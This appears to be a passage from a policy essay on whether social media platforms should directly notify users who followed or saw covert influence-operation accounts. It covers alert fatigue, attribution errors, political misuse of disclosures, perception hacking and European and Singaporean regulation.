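After Apple sent a batch of alerts in November 2021, several Thai activists who received them contacted Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware. The resulting inquiry confirmed infections with Pegasus, a powerful spyware program, among at least 30 people in Thailand. This shows that a rare alert can lead people to seek expert help, but not how often it does, because nobody counted the recipients who ignored it.

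These alerts warn the recipient that an attacker may be reading her messages, which is a personal danger she can do something about at once. A notice about an influence operation would lack these advantages. Someone who followed a fake think tank has suffered no obvious loss and may have nothing to fix. She could read the notice carefully, decide that it didn't matter much, and forget it. Sending fewer notices wouldn't prevent this, because the cause wouldn't be habituation or fatigue.

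People whom an operation recruited or impersonated are more like the spyware targets, because they too can act on what they learn. They would probably pay the most attention to notices over time.

### How many notices would there be?

Meta's August 2026 report allows a rough estimate. It gives follower numbers for 12 networks, which Meta removed mainly in the first half of the year. Together they had 778,600 followers, and two networks accounted for 60 per cent. The Israeli "Mother-Child" network had 280,500, and a network run from France and Spain, which used local-looking pages to target France and several African countries, had 189,600.

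Meta counted followers of Pages and of Instagram accounts separately, so anyone who followed both appears twice in the total. The total probably also includes fake accounts that the operators controlled. But it leaves out people who saw an advertisement, replied to a comment or read a shared post without following anything, and they may well outnumber the followers.

More than three billion people use Meta's apps every day. If Meta had notified every follower, about one user in 3,900 would have received a notice in those six months. At that rate, the average user would get one about every 1,900 years. If Meta also notified everyone who had seen the material, and this made the number of notices 100 times larger, the average user would get one about every 19 years.

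Some people would get more warnings than average. Exposure to the Russian tweets of 2016 was heavily concentrated in a small group, and a person who follows many partisan pages might have contact with several networks in a year. She would still see far fewer notices than the students in the app experiment, who saw about 71 warnings each in three weeks. Vance and colleagues' statistical model implies that each unchanging warning reduced the odds of heeding the next one by about 3 per cent. On that model, a person who starts by heeding 89 per cent of warnings would still heed about 87 per cent after five warnings. The comparison is loose, because refusing an app differs from reading a notice, and attention would have more time to recover between notices that came months apart.

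Repetition can even help. Kaiser and colleagues cite an experiment in which fact-check warnings lowered belief in false stories only after people had seen the warnings repeatedly. A second notice might likewise convince someone who had dismissed the first.

Herley's objection is also weaker when notices are rare. Reading one would take a minute every few years, whereas the users he described faced demands on their time every day. The notices would still need to be accurate, since false alarms can make people distrust later warnings. Seven of the students in Kaiser and colleagues' study distrusted the experimental warnings because of earlier false alarms or overly strict website filters, in some cases at school.

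The other alerts are a much bigger problem. Vance and colleagues cite a 2014 study of about 40,000 Android users who received nearly 26 notifications a day. Meta's apps now warn people about suspicious logins and attempts to link a new device to their account, and Meta also messages young people who had contact with terrorist networks. Tech Edition's *Meta outlines evolving scam and influence threats in latest adversarial report* noted that Meta's users were getting more alerts about risky behaviour, to help them spot scams. Each of these alerts may be useful, but someone who has dismissed a hundred of them may dismiss the next message that looks similar, whatever it contains.

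Direct notices would therefore need a distinct design more than a changing one. The 16 designs in the app experiment solved a problem caused by daily repetition, and these notices wouldn't be repeated daily. A company could reserve a format for them and show each one once on the full screen, with a copy in the user's inbox.

If a company instead alerted everyone about every takedown, 12 networks in six months would mean about two alerts a month for each user. Only about one alert in 46,000 would reach someone who had followed the network it described. Almost everyone could sensibly ignore the alerts, including many people who would later receive one about an account they followed.

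## Can a warning mislead, or help the people behind the operation?

A notice that people read and believe can still do harm. The company may be wrong about who ran an account. Even if it is right, politicians may use the notice against citizens who sincerely hold the same opinion. Operators may show the publicity to the people who pay them as proof of influence, and a notice that comes too early may help them get away. Mistaking a real person for an operator is probably the worst of these harms because it is so hard to undo. Political misuse and free publicity have come mostly from public announcements, and a private message to a few thousand followers would lead to much less of either. Nobody seems to have studied these risks with direct notices, so the evidence comes from a public dashboard, company reports and a Russian contractor's leaked files.

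### How sure can a company be?

A platform looks for technical traces, such as shared devices, and suspicious behaviour, such as accounts that post within minutes of each other or always praise the same page. Meta considers these signals difficult to hide entirely, even with AI. Tips from other companies reveal some of what a platform misses.

An AI company sees the operators at work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and asked for posts in the voices of ordinary Americans. They also had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports. From this, OpenAI judged that they were likely the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. In the report's second case, "Tech and Tariffs", one user called his accounts a "water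 army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI thought those operators were likely serving the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but it couldn't establish which institution they belonged to.

A company's confidence drops as its claims about an operation get broader. It may be nearly certain that a persona is invented, fairly sure that one team runs fifty such personas, less sure of the team's country, and unsure who is paying. Meta traced one network to France and Spain. It then found links to freelancers who were likely working for Russians trying to hide the network's origin, so stopping at the first location would probably have meant naming the wrong country.

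Motives are easy to get wrong too. In the 2020 *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, described spammers who looked at first like influence operations but were using American political issues to draw people to pages full of advertising. Something similar seems to be happening now. According to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, the analytics company Graphika found Facebook pages full of AI-generated images attacking data centres. Their administrators were often in Bangladesh, and the pages may have existed only to make money.

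Even a careful company will probably list some genuine people as part of a large network. If it lists n accounts and has a probability p of being right about each one, the expected number of genuine people on the list is n × (1 − p). For 200 accounts, that is 10 people at 95 per cent confidence and 2 at 99 per cent.

### The Hamilton 68 dispute

The best-known dispute over mistakes of this kind concerns Hamilton 68, a website rather than a platform. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, launched it in August 2017 to show the topics and links that about 600 Twitter accounts were promoting. The Alliance explained at the time, in *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, that the accounts had links to Russian influence efforts but that Russia didn't directly control all of them. One of the three networks the team sampled came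 from openly pro-Russian users.

Journalists and politicians often ignored that distinction and wrote about "Russian bots". Yoel Roth, who worked at Twitter and later ran its trust and safety team, examined the list. According to Soave (2023), in *Twitter Files*, he wrote that it "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots" and wanted to say so publicly. In another email, quoted by the Washington Times (2023), he said real people needed to know they had been "unilaterally labeled Russian stooges without evidence or recourse".

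Twitter didn't tell them. A communications official urged caution about criticising the Alliance in public. According to InfluenceWatch, the journalist Matt Taibbi, who published the emails about five years later, in January 2023, wrote that Twitter was afraid to take on a politically connected group.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy rejects most of this account. It points out that it never called every account a bot and repeatedly published reminders that some belonged to real users outside Russia. An algorithm had picked the most influential accounts in each network, and the team hadn't checked each one because it wanted to study how the accounts behaved as a group. It kept the list private to protect people from harassment. It adds that some of the supposedly ordinary users had contributed to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, or worked for outlets that Russian state media regularly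 retweeted. On Racket News, Taibbi stuck to his view that the dashboard had passed off real people's opinions as part of a Russian network.

The Alliance accurately describes what it published, but Roth was right to worry about how people would use it. Readers took a measure of the group as a judgment of each member. Keeping the list secret protected members from strangers, but it also prevented them from knowing they were on it and objecting. The Alliance closed the dashboard in December 2018. The version that replaced it tracked only accounts that were openly official or state-backed.

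Hamilton 68 is an imperfect guide to direct notices because a platform has login records that the Alliance lacked. But platforms can still misattribute accounts with those records. Twitter emailed people about accounts it had attributed to Russia, and later reattributed 228 of them to Venezuela.

Platforms delete these accounts anyway, so a defender of notices could argue that evidence good enough for a deletion is good enough for a message. This is mostly right, but a mistaken notice is harder to undo than a mistaken deletion. If a platform wrongly deletes a woman's account, it can restore it. If it has also told her 3,000 followers that she was a foreign operative, research on corrections suggests that some of them will go on believing it. The platform can limit the damage by stating only what it knows best. "We removed this account because it hid who was running it" is much safer than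 "You followed a Russian agent." The platform could also keep the list of recipients so that it can send them any correction.

### When the opinion is real

The campaign against American data centres is a good test of the second risk, because OpenAI's attribution seems sound and it described the campaign carefully, yet people still misused its findings.

The operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips and short comments about electricity prices. Some of the material drew on a real regional newspaper's report about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power plants bid to be available when demand is high. Fake accounts posted the comics and comments on X beside links to real news stories. They argued that data centres push up demand and households end up paying, which many Americans believe for their own reasons. When X disclosed the campaign again in August, it didn't call any of the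 claims false.

OpenAI had judged that the campaign found no real audience. Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations, told reporters, "The debate existed already," according to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

Some headlines said nearly the opposite, such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) and, more strongly, Hawkins's *Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers* (2026). Many people would have seen only the headline.

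Politicians and investors were already blaming foreign influence for opposition to data centres before OpenAI published anything. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that some of the local opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who was developing a giant data centre in Utah, claimed that a political consultancy and a nonprofit there, Alliance for a Better Utah, were Chinese "cells". Both denied it. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Industry groups were also blaming bots, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), while critics accused them of using China as a bogeyman.

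OpenAI's report gave these people evidence to cite. On the day it appeared, the office of Sen. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, announced that he had asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to manipulate opinion on data centres (*Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). Six weeks later, six House members made a similar request in a letter published by Rep. Lance Gooden's office (2026), citing OpenAI's report in their first footnote. They didn't mention that the campaign had hardly spread, and they asked the department to investigate advocacy groups and nonprofits, although OpenAI had not accused any American group of anything.

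Not every politician went that far. In House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, accepted that Americans had legitimate questions about data centres, and his office said the campaigns had received "no authentic engagement", a slightly stronger claim than OpenAI's own finding. A Chinese state newspaper also made use of the affair. Science and Technology Daily's *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* (2026) argued that blaming China would not win the industry public favour.

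Critics also pointed out that the companies giving the warnings had a stake in data centres. OpenAI needs them, and its report calls them "a foundation of US technological leadership". TNW's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing convenient. X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs companies that depend on data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters in August that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres had come from a big technology company with a "vested interest". OpenAI was also a target, as fake accounts that it linked to the Tech and Tariffs operation had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

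OpenAI's interest doesn't seem to have distorted its findings. It reported that the campaign had failed, which didn't help its case for more data centres, and independent researchers agree. Darren Linvill, who tracks influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR in June that his team hadn't found much. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the public claims of foreign involvement and found the evidence weak. A company's interest is more likely to affect which operations it publicises, and outsiders can't check that choice.

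It is hard to say how much the disclosures hurt real opponents. Opposition to local data centres reached 61 per cent in a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, up 12 points since early spring, so the accusation didn't end the movement. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, restricted construction that month and said he was responding to constituents, not to China. Individuals and small groups are more vulnerable than the movement as a whole. The organisers of the 2018 protest in Washington had to prove that they existed, and a small group under federal investigation faces a heavier burden.

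Notifying only people who had contact with the operation would have avoided nearly all of this, because there may have been nobody to notify. After X's announcement in August, Linvill searched a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in the company's screenshots. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he found 59 accounts with 90 posts and no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said, while X's announcement drew 3.2 million views. However, he had found only part of the 200 accounts, and X has published no figures on the others.

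The wording of a warning matters more when an operation has found an audience. The notice should identify the accounts without commenting on their argument. If the articles they linked to are genuine, the notice should state that too, because operators like to use credible sources. One Russian network that Meta removed this year promoted real Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy, and a notice listing "content used in the campaign" would have cast suspicion on those articles.

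### Operators who want people to notice them

Perception hacking is an attempt to make people believe that an operation is powerful, whether or not it is. The operators gain from that belief, so a warning can help them by spreading it. Eady and colleagues suspected that creating this belief was Russia's main achievement in 2016.

In 2024, journalists obtained a large leak of files from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind Doppelganger. That September, the US Justice Department published other internal documents from the firm when it seized 32 web domains. The firm mostly measured its own output, which doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. VSquare, an investigative outlet that worked on the leak, reported that one project for Germany and France had quotas of 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. The firm claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments in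 the first four months of 2024.

When the firm needed results, it took credit for events. After right-wing parties gained ground in the June 2024 European Parliament elections, one leaked document included a satisfied remark that people all over the world saw this as "a success of Russian propaganda", according to Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet. That reputation was valuable to the firm even without proof that it had caused the result.

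Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 of the documents for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. They concluded that people had overestimated Doppelganger's impact, that countermeasures had not had the intended effects, and that the firm had exploited those countermeasures to strengthen its own position. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University who also examined the files, said on the Lawfare podcast that fear of influence operations attracts more governments and contractors to the business, so believing in a huge threat helps to create a significant one.

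Publicity has become more central to the firm's work since then. VSquare reported on a newer leak covering the firm's operations in 2025 and plans for 2026, and Pamment saw "a pattern of reckless escalation" in it. A newsletter article, *Engineering Human Souls* by pdjukes, describes what the firm called "cognitive strikes", which are vandalism and staged provocations intended to dominate the news. In one case, somebody left severed pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside mosques in Paris. Such a stunt achieves very little if nobody reports it. Another Russian campaign, which researchers call Operation Overload or Matryoshka, has even emailed its own fakes to fact-checkers and asked them to investigate. A published debunking can then introduce the fake to people who had never seen it.

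However, Meta makes a serious case that constant pressure forces operators to keep changing their methods, which lowers the quality and reach of their campaigns. Doppelganger is a fair example. Its main advertising campaign on Meta's services now consists of images with a little text and no links, and it builds no audience. But Meta is judging its own work, and it admits that disruption seldom ends an operation for good.

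Most of Meta's evidence concerns blocking and removal, whereas the benefit the Social Design Agency got from its opponents probably came partly from publicity. Both accounts could therefore be true. Blocking uses up the operators' time and money, but a headline about Russia's most persistent influence campaign may help them recover some of the money from a client who has no other way to judge their performance.

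A private notice gives a contractor little to boast about compared with a headline. This year Meta removed a network linked to the Social Design Agency that posed as news brands such as "Pulse NWS Media" and had about 1,300 followers. Some of those followers would no doubt post screenshots of a notice. But if the notice gave the number of followers, the screenshots would be awkward for a firm that reports tens of millions of comments.

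### Too early and too late

The experiments reviewed earlier support warning people while an operation is still in contact with them. But investigators have a good reason to wait, because a notice about one account can alert the operators that all their other accounts are at risk.

OpenAI's June report shows that some operators already plan for detection. In the work reports they gave to ChatGPT, the people behind the data-centre campaign discussed keeping backup accounts, separating the activity of different accounts so that Facebook would not see the coordination, and anticipating enforcement. A team like that would use an early notice to work out what it had to replace.

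A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a network has 100 accounts with equal audiences. The company has found 30 and needs 21 more days to find the rest. If it waits, the 30 known accounts stay active for another 21 days, which makes 630 account-days of avoidable exposure. If it removes them now and tells their followers, the operators take precautions, and the other 70 accounts survive d days longer than they otherwise would have. Acting early does more good only if:

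70 × d < 630, so d < 9 days

If the company has found 80 of the 100 accounts, the same calculation allows a delay of up to 84 days. So it should usually wait while it knows only a small part of the network and act once it knows most of it, even if a few accounts are still missing. An election within the 21 days would change the answer, because exposure before the vote matters more than exposure after it.

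The argument for secrecy applies only before the takedown. When a company removes a network, the operators find out at once, and they learn almost nothing new from a notice sent to followers the same afternoon, as long as it leaves out how the company caught them. Secrecy therefore doesn't explain why followers hear nothing for months afterwards, though a live police investigation sometimes might, as it did for Tumblr.

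Late warnings can mislead people about when an operation was active. X announced the 200 accounts at the end of August, so people could easily assume they had been active all summer. Every post Linvill found dated from January, and X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gather any followers. Deseret News (2026) reported that X's statement prompted Senator Dave McCormick to write that "they want America divided, afraid to build, and dependent," in reaction to posts that were about seven months old. A notice or announcement should give the dates when the accounts were active.

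Some operations don't end, which is a problem for a platform that waits until one is over to warn users. Doppelganger went quiet on Meta's services for more than a month from late January, and a company waiting for it to end could reasonably have concluded that it had. The operators then returned with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, where their advertisements accused the opposition Tisza party of shady deals with Brussels.

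Meanwhile, the people behind Doppelganger had been building smaller campaigns that did attract followers. Besides the network of imitation news brands, Meta removed two networks that it attributed to ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation that American prosecutors have tied to Doppelganger. One was the network behind "Ani, 25, Berlin", which backed a Russian-Armenian billionaire and the "Strong Armenia" party in Armenia's election and had about 20,000 followers. The other targeted Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries, and had about 8,900 followers. It ran opinion surveys full of leading questions, in Moldova under the name of an invented research institute, and then advertised the results as reliable statistics. Together the three networks had about 30,200 followers, with anyone who followed both a Page and an Instagram account counted twice.

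Meta didn't have to wait for Doppelganger to end before warning these people. It could have written to each network's followers on the day it removed that network, and added that the same operators would probably be back under other names. These notices would have been most useful in Hungary, where followers of the fake local media that Meta removed this spring could have read them before they voted.

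## Who should issue the warning, and should it be required?

Only the platform can find the people who followed a fake account and write to them. A government may know more about who ran the account, and an outside researcher may be easier to believe, but neither has the list of followers. No country seems to require platforms to send these notices. Singapore can order platforms to carry a government message but hasn't publicly used that power. In Europe, large platforms promised in 2022 to test warnings to exposed users, and most have since dropped the promise. Researchers have studied whether a correction's effect depends on who issues it, but apparently never for notices about influence operations.

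### Four possible messengers

| Messenger | What it knows | Whom it can reach | Who may doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Logins, shared devices, and who followed or replied | Those users, individually | People who think it has a stake in the issue |
| AI company | The operators' prompts and sometimes their work reports | Its own customers, including the operators | People who suspect a commercial motive |
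| Government | Intelligence about who is paying | Anyone who follows the news | Supporters of rival parties |
| Independent body | Public posts, and whatever companies share | Its own readers and the press | People who distrust its funders |

It is awkward for a government to issue the warning when the operation is about its own record. In its EU report for the second half of 2025, Meta described a network of 55 Facebook accounts, 36 Pages and 23 groups that it linked to an individual in Poland. The operators criticised the Polish government and the mayor of Warsaw, and promoted the opposition Law and Justice party. About 49,000 accounts followed the Pages. A government announcement would have warned voters about the government's own critics. Meta could have told followers, without taking a side, that the personas were invented, but its report doesn't mention notifying them.

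An AI company would do best to pass its evidence to the platform. A notice from Meta about the Burke Institute could have included OpenAI's finding that 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies. Readers could check for themselves whether an article was copied, so they wouldn't have to trust either company.

Independent bodies are better placed to check warnings than to send them. The team behind Hamilton 68 worked without login records, and its list of accounts included real people. An outside body with access to a platform's evidence could examine a sample of notices and hear complaints from people who thought the company had misjudged them. Spyware warnings are a partial precedent, since Apple alerts the targets and Citizen Lab has confirmed infections. Meta also lets approved researchers study networks it has removed, and counts more than 100 independent reports based on that archive, but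 those researchers see the material after Meta has decided what the network was.

### Does the name on the warning matter?

Who issues the warning matters somewhat, mostly to people who already distrust the issuer. In the experiment in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland that compared warnings before and after misinformation, some of the 5,228 participants also learned that the message came from the European Commission. Naming the Commission made no significant difference overall, but among people with little trust in the European Union, a correction that carried the Commission's name did less to reduce the credibility of the misinformation.

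Fact-checkers face the same problem in the United States, where Republicans trust them less than Democrats do. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 people. On average, labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 per cent and sharing by 24.7 per cent. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 per cent, about half the average effect on belief and two-thirds of the average effect on sharing. The labels did not cause the backlash that people often predict for this group.

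Explaining a warning may matter more than who issues it. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans posts with either a bare flag or a written note explaining what was misleading. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more, mainly because of the explanation and much less because ordinary users had written it.

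People can also be persuasive when they speak against their own interest. Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested corrections of the rumour that Barack Obama's health law would set up "death panels" to decide who received care. A correction from a Republican politician, whose party opposed the law, worked better than one from a Democrat or a neutral source. Similarly, followers of a persona that favours one party might listen most to a member of that party. A company would probably struggle to recruit a politician for every notice, but a government alert could carry the names of officials from several parties.

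All these experiments concerned headlines and rumours, where the reader has to decide whether a claim is true. A user who gets a notice about an influence operation is told that a person she followed doesn't exist. She can't check that herself, so the messenger's reputation may matter more than it did in the experiments.

### Government alerts in Canada and the United States

Canada tested public alerts during its 2025 election. A task force of intelligence, police and foreign ministry officials, known as SITE, briefed the press regularly during the campaign. On 7 April, three weeks before the vote, it disclosed an operation on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app. Youli-Youmian, a popular news account that Canadian intelligence linked to a Communist Party commission in Beijing, had published posts about Prime Minister Mark Carney. SITE judged that other activity had artificially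 boosted the posts, which peaked on 10 and 25 March. It estimated that they drew 85,000 to 130,000 interactions and one to three million views.

Two weeks later SITE described a campaign against Joseph Tay, a Conservative candidate in Toronto, that included a mock "wanted" poster. The Hong Kong police had offered a reward for Tay's arrest. Officials had now disclosed attacks on candidates from both main parties, which would have made it harder for critics to accuse them of helping the governing Liberals.

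These alerts did several things well. SITE's WeChat disclosure estimated the operation's reach and came out 13 days after the second peak, while Meta took months to report the network it removed before Hungary's election. SITE could also report a modest operation without declaring the election in danger, because Canada leaves that judgement to a panel of five senior civil servants, who make an announcement only if they think an incident threatens a free and fair vote.

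The alert's weakness was its delivery, since SITE was talking to reporters while the people who had seen the posts were on WeChat. Canadian officials raised the matter with Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat and the only body able to notify those readers. Nobody seems to have measured how many of them heard about the alert or what they made of it.

American agencies were even faster in 2024. On 24 October a video spread online that appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. Local election officials said it was fake, and the next day the FBI and two other federal agencies attributed it to Russian operators.

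The Trump administration dismantled much of this system in 2025. In February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency put on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation in April, and in August the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials accused some of these offices of helping to censor Americans. When the campaign against data centres came to light in 2026, the public therefore heard about it from OpenAI and X, which both had an interest in data centres, and had no federal alert to compare with the companies' accounts.

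### Singapore's power to order a message

Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act lets the government put its own warning on other people's services. The parts on "hostile information campaigns" took effect on 7 July 2022, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. Under a "must-carry direction", social media services, telecoms companies, newspapers and broadcasters have to carry a message about a campaign. According to Marketing-Interactive, this applies even if the campaign's content never appeared on their services. The ministry's *FAQs on Countering Foreign Interference by Hostile Information Campaigns* state that ignoring a direction is an offence.

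The power lets the government reach a platform's users without relying on the news, which solves the delivery problem Canada had. But the act gives one minister a lot of control. Under the Parliament of Singapore's bill, *Foreign Interference*, the minister authorises the directions, can do so in anticipation of a campaign, and hears requests to reconsider them.

There is no public record that Singapore has used it. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *FICA HIC Directions Issued*, last updated on 30 January 2026, lists only one set of orders, though it leaves out requests for technical assistance. On 19 July 2024 the ministry ordered X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok to block 95 accounts for users in Singapore. *In first exercise of FICA, MHA orders social media sites to block*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, links the accounts to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman. Between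 17 April and 10 May, 92 accounts had published more than 120 posts with videos about Singapore's change of prime minister. The block came ten weeks after the last of those posts. The ministry announced the block in a news release, so users who had watched the videos would have had to follow the news to learn why the accounts had vanished.

Singapore has used a similar power over false statements much more often. Its 2019 law on online falsehoods lets ministers require the publication of correct facts, as The Star's *Singapore to counter algorithm manipulation during election period with FICA* (2025) explains. Several of the first orders concerned posts by opposition politicians and government critics. Facebook worded its first such label to make clear that the law required it and that the judgement was the government's. The label would have informed readers who trusted the government, but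 those who didn't might have taken it as a reason to believe the post.

### Europe's promise to test warnings

The European Union has come closest to making platforms study direct notices. Its Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement, and the signatories strengthened it in 2022. Each company chooses which of the code's 128 measures to sign. *The Code*, published on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's website, defines disinformation broadly enough to include influence operations.

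Under Measure 21.2, signatories promise to carry out or support studies of "warnings or updates targeted to users" who had engaged with material that the company later acted against. They must take into account scientific evidence, the nature of their service and users' privacy preferences. They also agree to discuss the findings with the Code's task force, a standing group of signatories and EU bodies, and to publish them where possible.

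This is a duty to run experiments, not to warn anyone. Avaaz's *EU Disinformation Code* (2022), a statement by ten of the organisations that joined the Code, complained that most major platforms had agreed only to test retroactive warnings, although the group thought the science already supported them. For influence operations, testing first was reasonable because notices about them were untested.

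It is a little unclear whether the measure covers an invented persona who posts only opinions. The measure refers to content that breaks the policies in the Code's chapter on users, which mostly concern harmful false information, while a different chapter covers fake accounts and coordinated behaviour. Meta seems to read the measure broadly, since its reports count its rules on inauthentic behaviour among the relevant policies.

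The Code gained legal weight on 1 July 2025, when it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Independent auditors now check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed, and the European Commission uses the Code as a benchmark to judge whether they are reducing the risks their services create. Signing remains voluntary, but according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, a platform that declines a commitment must show that its alternative works at least as well.

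The companies cut back their commitments before the audits began. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group that has also signed the Code, counted an average of 77 measures per service in 2022 and 53 in January 2025. Measure 21.2 was among those dropped.

| Company | What it did about Measure 21.2 |
|---|---|
| TikTok | Declined it in January 2025 as "not practicable" |
| Meta | Declined it in January 2025, but listed it as signed in its report for the second half of that year, with no entry under it |
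| Google | Reported nothing on the whole commitment for YouTube in the second half of 2025 |
| X | Left the Code in 2023 |

TikTok's (2025) stated reason was that it "does not currently deploy targeted warnings or updates to users". But the measure calls for research, which a company would normally do before sending any warnings. Meta (2025) argued that its work under the measure overlapped entirely with its fact-checking commitments and would complicate an audit. Those commitments concern cooperation with fact-checkers, who never see most influence networks before Meta deletes them. Meta's *Report March 2025* (2025) still listed the measure as signed but reported no new steps or test results under it.

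Cost can't fully explain the lack of direct warnings. Google estimated that YouTube showed information panels about five billion times in the EU in six months, and labels for altered or synthetic content another 5.3 billion times. These are general messages or labels on live videos, but Google described its public bulletins as its primary source of information about influence operations.

The reports also leave out other information. In the first set, 55 per cent of the answers to qualitative questions were missing or incomplete, according to an academic review described in The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. Meta's latest report has a field for each influence network's impact on genuine users, but Meta left it blank for the Polish network.

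### Should the law require notices?

The best argument for a legal duty is that companies have little reason to warn users voluntarily. Warning a user means admitting that the platform let a stranger deceive her, perhaps for months, and if the company stays silent, she has no way of knowing. Reporters and senators had to press Facebook in 2017 before it offered even a tool for checking. In Europe, platforms also dropped commitments just as auditors were about to enforce them.

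European law already requires comparable notices. Under the Digital Services Act, an online marketplace that learns a trader sold an illegal product must inform everyone who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. Data protection law requires companies to tell people about a data breach that puts them at high risk. Platforms must also explain their decision to people whose accounts they restrict. Meta and TikTok both signed a measure in the Code that promises these users reasons and a way to appeal, so a person running a fake account has a stronger claim to an explanation than the people who followed it.

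The comparison with products and breaches is imperfect. A regulator can say whether a product is illegal or a password has leaked. An influence operation mostly consists of lawful speech by people who lie about who they are, and the harm to a typical follower is probably small.

In the United States, a duty to warn would also have to survive the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as disinformation and foreign political interference, finding that it probably compelled companies to express opinions on contested subjects. Courts have been more willing to let governments require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commerce. A notice that an account hid who was running it might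 qualify. One that called the account a Russian propaganda outlet probably wouldn't, and it would also be more likely to be wrong.

Some laws leave more room for political abuse than others. In Singapore, a minister can write the message and decide when it goes out. A law that only required companies to pass on their own findings would give a government less to misuse, though a regulator could still press harder for notices about operations that hurt the governing party. Routine outside review of the evidence, including cases where the company sent no notice, would make such bias easier to spot.

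A fixed deadline would also make a company more likely to name the wrong people, because it would be rushing to meet it. The law could avoid most of this risk by counting the deadline from the takedown, when the company has already decided that its evidence justifies deleting accounts, and by not requiring the warning to name who ran the operation.

That solution has a weakness that is probably the most serious objection to any duty. If finding an operation creates an obligation, a company can reduce its obligations by finding fewer operations or calling them something else. Meta reported removing 692 million fake accounts worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. The two European influence networks it disclosed for the same six months contained 59 Facebook accounts between them. An unscrupulous company could include a network of that size in its general total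 without disclosing it, and no outsider would be likely to notice. A company afraid of fines might instead notify everyone who had ever scrolled past a post, which would make the useful notices easy to miss.

Lawmakers don't seem close to requiring anyone to warn users. The European Commission's Democracy Shield, a plan announced in November 2025, centres on coordination between authorities, support for fact-checkers and a crisis protocol. The members of Congress who reacted to OpenAI's report on data centres wanted the Justice Department to investigate, but didn't ask for users to be notified.

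A duty to test notices is easier to justify than a duty to send them, because the main uncertainty is whether they work. Testing would cost little and wouldn't force a company to make claims it couldn't support about an operation. Companies could notify a random part of an operation's audience and publish the results, even if unfavorable. Measure 21.2 already describes most of this, but it would need to set a deadline, state clearly that it covers fake accounts, and be mandatory.
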